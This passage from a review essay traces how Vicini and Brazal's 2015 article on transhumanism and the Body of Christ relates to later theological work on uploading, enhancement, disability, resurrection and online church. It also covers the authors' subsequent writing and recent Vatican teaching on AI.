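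The other themes give even less support to the case against uploading. If Christ is present in nonhuman bodies, he is presumably present in the server, but that wouldn't make the server the same person as the woman whose mind was uploaded to it. Solidarity gives a reason to object to the cost of uploading, but that objection would no longer apply if uploading became cheap. The case against uploading therefore rests on embodiment and on a claim about personal identity that the article asserts but doesn't defend.

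### What the image leaves undecided

Vicini and Brazal use the image of the body both to approve and to forbid. That is reasonable in itself, as people use the image of a family both to praise care and to condemn neglect, but the meaning of "body" changes. Jesus' body was flesh and bled, while the church is a body whose members live far apart, and it continues as they die and others replace them. An enthusiast for uploading could say that the church sounds very like a network, and Vicini and Brazal rather invite the comparison by writing of the "(cyber-)Body of Christ". To exclude uploading, they have to give the flesh of Jesus priority over the other meanings, but they never say that it has priority, or why.

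They also can't expect non-Christians to accept the Body of Christ as a guide to technology such as brain implants. Some of their conclusions can stand without it. One can defend fair access on grounds of justice alone, and argue from how people learn and think that a mind needs a living body, but sacramentality has no secular equivalent.

Christians can share the image of the Body of Christ and still disagree about transhumanism. The Christian Transhumanist Association affirms the renewal of creation and of the body, and its vision of technology does not include a future without bodies. Its members could accept nearly everything Vicini and Brazal say about the Body of Christ, but they would still reject the article's conclusion that transhumanist proposals seem unsuitable for any present or future problem in health care.

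### Burdett on habits

The theologian Michael Burdett (2021), in *Incarnation, Posthumanism and Performative Anthropology*, thinks Christian critics of posthumanism should look at what people do. Most of these critics instead compare its beliefs with their own. Burdett starts from four marks of the posthuman listed by the literary scholar N. Katherine Hayles: preferring information to matter, having a self that extends beyond the body, treating the body as a tool, and living seamlessly with intelligent machines. He argues that people acquire these as habits, through the body, much as they pick up an accent, though Hayles tends to describe them as ideas. He relies on the sociologist Pierre Bourdieu's concept of *habitus*, the dispositions that people absorb from a group and act on without much reflection. A Christian who rejects posthumanism in theory may therefore still be living a posthuman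 life if she takes a phone to bed every night and ignores her husband.

Burdett's remedy is the Eucharist, which he treats as training, whereas Vicini and Brazal treat it as a symbol that helps Christians think about matter and machines. In his account, people leave their screens, gather in one place, walk to the altar, kneel and eat, and so learn to offer and celebrate where they might otherwise manipulate and control. This gives Christians something to do, which Vicini and Brazal's article mostly does not. It also fits poorly with Brazal's later work, since Jacoba and Brazal (2025), in *Cyberchurch*, propose a model of the church for a digital age.

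His evidence is thin. He compares a photograph of St Peter's Square in 2005 with one from 2013, which shows thousands of glowing screens, and concludes that the faithful preferred to experience the moment through their phones. But they had gone to the square in person, and hardly anyone owned a smartphone in 2005. He also admits that his nieces and nephews know him better because of Skype.

His best example weakens his argument. Following the theologian William Cavanaugh, he says the Chilean church failed to resist torture under Pinochet because it understood the Eucharist in purely mystical terms. So Chilean Catholics were already performing the rite but lacked the right understanding of it. The Corinthians also held their supper, and used it to humiliate the poor. Practice may well form people, but these cases suggest that how it forms them depends on what they believe.

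### Resurrection as a rival hope

Although their title refers to a longing for transcendence, Vicini and Brazal say little about resurrection, the oldest Christian answer to it. They describe the risen Christ as a symbol of God's vindication of Jesus for siding with the excluded, but never contrast his resurrection with Kurzweil's backups. They don't explain why, though perhaps, as ethicists concerned with present injustice, they feared that a promise of life after death would look like another flight from suffering bodies. The omission still leaves a gap in their argument. Transhumanists offer more life to people who are afraid of dying. Vicini and Brazal end the article by offering them the presence of the Spirit in just relationships, but people can want those relationships very much and still fear death.

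Comparing transhumanist and Christian hopes about death would have helped Brazal and Vicini. Transhumanists hope to avoid death by their own efforts, whereas Christians expect to die and to receive new life from God as a gift. Christians also hope for the dead of every generation. Uploading could save only people still alive when it became available, so it would exclude everyone who had already died.

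The Australian theologian Andrew Sloane (2023) does make the comparison in *Disposable Bodies, Disabled Minds, and Christian Hope*, asking what each hope offers people with severe intellectual disabilities. He imagines a child whose brain lost oxygen at birth, who has no language and meets other people mainly through their touch. He argues that such a child would be isolated in a virtual world. He also writes about his brother Alisdair, who suffered a brain injury in a bicycle accident at eight and struggled to form new memories until he died at seventeen. Engineers who wanted to include Alisdair would probably repair his mind first, and somebody would have to decide what counted as repaired. The same question arises with a brain implant when the patient can't say what she wants.

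Sloane doubts that engineers would admit such people at all. He bases this prediction, which could be wrong, on the inequalities of present-day medicine and the privileged position of many transhumanists.

Sloane acknowledges that Christians face a similar question. If God heals disabilities in the resurrection, does he erase the people whom those disabilities shaped? The theologian Amos Yong finds it hard to imagine someone with Down's syndrome as the same person without the extra chromosome. Sloane bases his answer on the wounds of the risen Christ. Another theologian, Maja Whitaker, reads them as open wounds that still disable. Sloane objects that a man with open nail wounds could not have broken bread, and that one with an open spear wound in his chest could hardly have held a conversation. He concludes that they are healed marks, which keep a person's history visible after the injury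 has gone. Alisdair, likewise, would rise healed and still recognisably himself. Vicini and Brazal could use this reading to honour a disabled life as a form of difference without discouraging anyone from treating the disability.

Sloane's hope of resurrection has its own problem with identity. If a computer could run two copies of a mind, a God who can remake Alisdair could presumably make two of him. Christians who believe in a soul that survives death can say that it links the risen man to the boy who died, but Sloane is a physicalist and doubts that such a soul exists. He holds that bodily continuity, experience, relationships and a life story help to make someone the same person. Death interrupts bodily continuity, and a transhumanist could claim that a good enough upload has the other three.

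## How was the article taken up in moral theology?

There is little sign that moral theologians took up the article. At least five later works treat very similar subjects without citing Vicini and Brazal. One is an article on digital embodiment by the Christian ethicist Kate Ott. The other four appeared between 2024 and 2026 and come from Milwaukee, Salamanca, Belo Horizonte and Manila. Five works are too few to measure the article's readership, and other scholars may well have cited it, but one would expect works like these to cite it.

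The article's form may be part of the reason, since readers of a survey often cite the books it led them to and not the survey itself. Theologians who write about transhumanism also have their own standard authorities, such as Ron Cole-Turner, who has published on the subject for years. Vicini and Brazal wrote one article on it together and then worked separately.

### Similar arguments without a citation

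Jenkins (2025), in *Transhumanism and Catholic Social Teaching*, comes closest to Vicini and Brazal's argument from the Body of Christ. He fears a two-tier humanity in which the rich buy longer lives and better minds, and everyone else loses standing. He quotes Galatians 3:28 against this, as they did, and adds the verse from 1 Corinthians 12 about the weaker parts of the body, which they did not quote.

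Jenkins is much friendlier to enhancement than they are. He follows Pierre Teilhard de Chardin, a Jesuit palaeontologist who believed the universe evolves towards greater complexity and consciousness, and finally union with God at what he called the Omega Point. On this view, technology that extends human thought could continue something God began. Jenkins judges transhumanism by five principles of Catholic social teaching, the church's doctrine on social and economic life: natural law, human dignity, human flourishing, the common good and care for creation. He accepts implants that restore hearing and thinks greater intelligence might help people flourish. He objects to treating the body as hardware to upgrade or discard, and to heavy spending on speculative enhancements while many people lack basic necessities.

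Jenkins locates the image of God in human reason and says that our descendants will bear that image more fully as reason grows. He also says that all *Homo sapiens* bear it equally, whatever their cognitive ability. These claims can both hold if the whole species changes together over thousands of years. But they conflict if enhanced and unenhanced people live side by side, because the first would imply that enhanced people bear the image more fully. That would create the two-tier humanity that Jenkins quotes Paul to oppose. Vicini and Brazal avoid this problem because they read Paul as saying that no such difference determines a person's worth.

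Brazal and Vicini let the self adapt to technology "only up to a point" but never said where that point was. González López (2025) tries to define it in *¿Es posible un transhumanismo cristiano?* He sets three tests for using morphological freedom, the claimed right to change one's own body: the change should heal or prevent harm at a reasonable risk, it should not divide society into the enhanced and the rest, and nobody should look to it for salvation.

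He develops the first test using four conditions from a 2004 document by the International Theological Commission, a group of theologians that advises the Vatican. The operation must deal with a part of the body that is damaged or directly causes serious danger. There must be no equivalent alternative, the chance of success must justify the risks, and the patient must consent. A speech implant for a woman who cannot speak after a stroke would probably pass, though someone would have to decide whether a spelling board counts as an equivalent alternative. An implant that let a healthy man see in the dark would fail the first condition.

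González López thinks many proposals for enhancing healthy people fail the first two conditions, but he accepts moderate enhancements such as a stronger immune system and "proportionate" cognitive aids. The stronger immune system is easy enough to defend, because his first condition covers prevention as well as cure. But a cognitive aid for a healthy person neither repairs damage nor averts danger, so he needs to explain why it meets that condition.

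González López concludes that a critical, moderate Christian transhumanism is possible, whereas Vicini and Brazal found transhumanist proposals unsuitable for health care. They disagree partly about what "transhumanism" means. He also rejects any proposal that treats the body as a thing, breaks a person's identity or promises salvation by technical means, and uploading arguably does all three. His references include Burdett's article on technology and the Body of Christ, so he knew that theologians had applied the image to this subject.

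The article's sources overlap most with those of Cunha (2026) in *Humanidade em redes*. Like Vicini and Brazal, he draws on Haraway's cyborg and Latour's networks of people and things, and he treats the smartphone as an extension of the body. He wants theologians to stop picturing the human being as a self-contained individual and to start from relationships with God, other people and the world. He also uses the word "posthumanism" more carefully than they did. He distinguishes the posthumanism of Bostrom and Kurzweil, which he describes as close to a religion, from that of Haraway and the theorist Karen Barad, which he adopts.

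Cunha adds a challenge from decolonial theory, which studies how colonial power outlived the colonies. On this account, European theologians presented their description of Europeans as a description of human beings in general. Vicini and Brazal asked who was missing from cyborg society, while Cunha asks who had the authority to define the human. He also draws on the German Protestant theologian Jürgen Moltmann, for whom God suffered on the cross with the victims of history. Cunha uses the cross to identify the victims of technological progress, much as Vicini and Brazal used it to speak of the "nobodies". Like Moltmann, he regards the future as God's gift rather than the product of human progress. He therefore avoids the 2015 article's difficulty in reconciling a spirit that rises from the network with one that comes from God.

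The most surprising omission is in Simeon's *Empowered Parental Responsibility* (2024), because the paper comes from De La Salle University in Manila, where Brazal has supervised doctoral research, and has "cyber technologies" as its main term. Simeon adopts the philosopher Regina Rini's suggestion that people should relate to intelligent machines as parents do to children. On this view, developers have the duties of those who bring a child into existence, and users have the duties of those who agree to raise one. Simeon says both need a "technological conversion", modelled on the ecological conversion Pope Francis called for in his 2015 encyclical *Laudato si'*.

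Simeon's picture of technology as a child differs from the cyborg, in which a device becomes part of the body. Simeon at least addresses machines that people treat as if they were someone else, which Vicini and Brazal neglected and which matter more now that so many people talk to chatbots. But the comparison with parents doesn't suit Simeon's purpose very well, because Simeon wants people to regain and keep control of their technology, while parents raise children so that they can one day stop controlling them.

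### Vicini after 2015

The journal's author page, *Andrea Vicini, S.J.*, lists his review of Brent Waters's *Christian Moral Theology in the Emerging Technoculture: From Posthuman Back to Human*. In 2021 he returned to the subject in "Posthumanism in Popular Culture", for an issue of the journal *Concilium* on posthumanism and the incarnation. He had opened a 2015 article with Johnny Depp, and the 2021 title suggests that he still thought films and other entertainment worth a theologian's attention. Vicini's CV, which runs to July 2023, lists no other journal article after 2015 with "posthumanism" in its title, and none with "cyborg" or "Body of Christ".

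By then Vicini was writing more about artificial intelligence. He published an article on its use in health care in 2020 and one on social control in 2022. Social control also figures in the plot of *Transcendence*, though governments and companies can monitor and steer people without uploading a human mind. The special issue of the *Journal of Moral Theology* that carried the 2022 article also included a conversation about AI between Vicini and ten colleagues, among them Noreen Herzfeld, from whom he and Brazal had taken Kurzweil's remark about backups.

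Vicini also contributed to *Encountering Artificial Intelligence*, a book by a research group attached to the Vatican's Dicastery for Culture and Education. The group asks whether a machine could be a person and what relationships with machines do to human beings. The first question reverses the one he and Brazal asked in 2015, which was whether a human being could become a machine and survive.

Most of Vicini's other work in these years concerns public health. He co-edited one volume on climate change, pollution and the health of the poor, and another on cancer as a global pandemic, and he wrote several articles on COVID-19 and vaccines. In a sense he followed Tom Koch's advice to put basic needs before microchips, but this focus should not be traced to the article. His work on cyborgs was a departure from his longer-standing interest in the common good, a phrase already in the titles of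 his doctoral thesis of 2000 and his 2008 book on human genetics.

Vicini's most recent statement on technology appears among the faculty responses in Boston College's *'Magnifica Humanitas'*. He comments on Pope Leo XIV's encyclical of the same name, a formal papal letter on artificial intelligence issued in May 2026. Vicini praises the pope for setting AI within the whole of Catholic social doctrine, and lists its principles as human dignity, the common good, the universal destination of goods (the idea that the earth's resources are meant for everyone), subsidiarity, solidarity and social justice. He warns against developing AI in ways that would "increase inequities and social injustice".

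Solidarity is the only one of the 2015 article's four themes that he names in this comment. He mentions neither the Body of Christ nor any wish to escape the body. Because the comment is only two paragraphs about someone else's text, it can't show that he has given up those ideas, but it does show which ideas he turned to first. A non-Christian can largely share these, unlike the idea of the Body of Christ.

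### Brazal and the online church

Brazal moved in nearly the opposite direction, from technology in general towards the church. Her author page at Theological Studies lists two later articles. In "Church as Sacrament of Yin-yang Harmony" she uses the East Asian idea of yin and yang, opposites that complete each other and shift with the context, to rethink the relations between men and women and between clergy and laity. In 2015 she and Vicini had drawn on Haraway to blur the border between male and female. Here she draws on Daoism and keeps the two poles but makes them fluid.

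"Synodality and the New Media" begins from Pope Francis's wish for a church in which all members deliberate together, including those on the margins and even those who have left. Brazal points out that wider participation will inevitably bring disagreement and conflict. This is a more practical worry than any in the 2015 article, where the goal was to bring excluded people into the network and there was hardly any discussion of what they might say to each other afterwards.

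Brazal's fullest treatment of digital life since 2015 is *Cyberchurch*, which grew out of Rico Jacoba's doctoral thesis under her supervision. Jacoba and Brazal propose that Christians think of the online church as a neighbourhood of *kapwa*. The Filipino word means something like "fellow human being", but it implies that the self is shared with others. Roman Globokar, a Slovenian theologian who endorsed the book, explains it as the Other who is both "one of us" and "not-one of us". Jacoba and Brazal compare it with the ideas of Emmanuel Levinas, the French philosopher who held that ethics begins with the demand another person makes on me. They also extend *kapwa* to nature, which recalls the 2015 article's claim that Christ is present in all bodies.

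For a biblical model, Jacoba and Brazal turn to the Good Samaritan, who stops to help a wounded stranger after a priest and a Levite have passed by. The parable suits the internet better than the supper at Corinth did, because the Samaritan had no prior tie to the wounded man, and internet users are mostly strangers too. But it is limited as a model, because one person helping another can't do much about the price of mobile data. Jacoba and Brazal seem aware of this, since a section of their chapter on the parable is about transforming structures as well as individuals.

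Brazal most clearly kept the article's concern with the digital divide. Jacoba and Brazal call it a pressing challenge, because a church that meets online shuts out people who can't connect, and they keep the older word "cyber-exclusion". But they report that 83.8 percent of Filipinos were online in January 2025, so those left out are now a minority in Brazal's own country. Exclusion may be lonelier for a minority, since everyone else assumes they can join.

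The 2015 article uses Second Life as its main evidence of aggression online. *Cyberchurch*, a later book, describes an Anglican cathedral and an Adventist congregation there. The two accounts are compatible, since a virtual world can contain both aggression and good churches, but *Cyberchurch* is plainly more hopeful about what people can do in Second Life.

The article's treatment of embodiment is harder to apply to online fellowship, because it warns against fleeing into the internet. Jacoba and Brazal rely on Matthew 18:20, where Jesus promises to be present wherever two or three gather in his name, and they hold that real fellowship can flourish when people cannot meet in person. To support this, they write that most scholars in the 1990s regarded the internet as a "disembodied space", but that research has since moved towards treating online and offline religion as parts of one life.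 They discuss Filipino migrants in the Middle East who follow a church centre's Facebook page. For a domestic worker whose employer won't let her out on a Sunday, this may be the only way to pray with others.

That answers the charge of escapism, at least for people who have no choice. It doesn't settle what happens to the Eucharist online, which was one of the four meanings of the Body of Christ in the 2015 article. Nobody can receive bread through a screen, and the Vatican stated in 2002 that there are no sacraments on the internet. *Cyberchurch* has a section on the online church as a sacrament in the broader sense of a sign of God's presence. A Catholic could accept that and still say that a congregation that never shares the Eucharist lacks what makes it one body.

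The book has no chapter devoted to artificial intelligence. In the introduction, Jacoba and Brazal mention its growing influence mainly as a reason for the church to rethink how it reaches people. Vicini has therefore continued to work on the technology and Brazal on the community, which perhaps supports the guess that each wrote the half of the article on that subject.

### The Vatican on bodies and machines

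Official Catholic teaching has since made two points close to Vicini and Brazal's criticisms of transhumanism. In *Antiqua et nova*, a January 2025 note on artificial and human intelligence, the Vatican's departments for doctrine and for culture and education describe the human being as "essentially embodied" and deny that the body is a mere shell around an immaterial core. They also warn that AI could reinforce a "medicine for the rich", in which the well-off get personalised prevention while others struggle to see a doctor at all.

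None of this shows that anyone in Rome had read Brazal and Vicini. Vicini's research group belonged to one of the two departments, so he had colleagues there, but both texts repeat much older doctrine. The Second Vatican Council taught in 1965 that a human being, "though made of body and soul", is one, in a passage that Jenkins also quotes. Catholics who apply that teaching to computers will tend to reach similar conclusions independently.

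The doctrine does give some support to the article's undefended premise against uploading, that a person is a living body and cannot continue without one. Catholics can cite *Antiqua et nova* for the first half, since it says that body and soul form a single nature. The second half is harder for Catholics to defend, because they also believe that the soul survives death and waits for the resurrection. They can reply that God keeps the soul in existence and that no engineer could move it to a server. None of this will make the premise more persuasive to a transhumanist who doesn't believe in souls.

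Leo signed *Magnifica Humanitas* on the 135th anniversary of *Rerum novarum*, the encyclical on industrial labour that founded modern Catholic social teaching. He presented it in person alongside Christopher Olah, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, and others. Its subject is wider, and Michael McCarthy, a Jesuit dean at Boston College, was struck by how little of it concerns AI as such. He thinks the pope is mainly interested in whether new technology weakens people's capacity to build a common life.

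The encyclical's discussion of inequality concerns different people from the article's. Vicini and Brazal focused mainly on people with no network connection or a poor one. According to Sam Ransbotham, who teaches business analytics at Boston College, Leo warns that AI must not remain in the hands of a few. A farmer with a good phone and a free chatbot is no longer excluded by the digital divide as the article described it, but he has no say over the company that runs the chatbot. Vicini and Brazal touched on this lack of control only when they cited John Paul II on communication policy.

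The pope also writes that "no computational system, however sophisticated, can create a heart that gives itself", a sentence that another of the Boston College respondents singles out. This claim is relevant to chatbots presented as friends or advisers. It is less useful against Kurzweil, who could agree that a computer will never create such a heart and still hope to copy one from a person who already has it.
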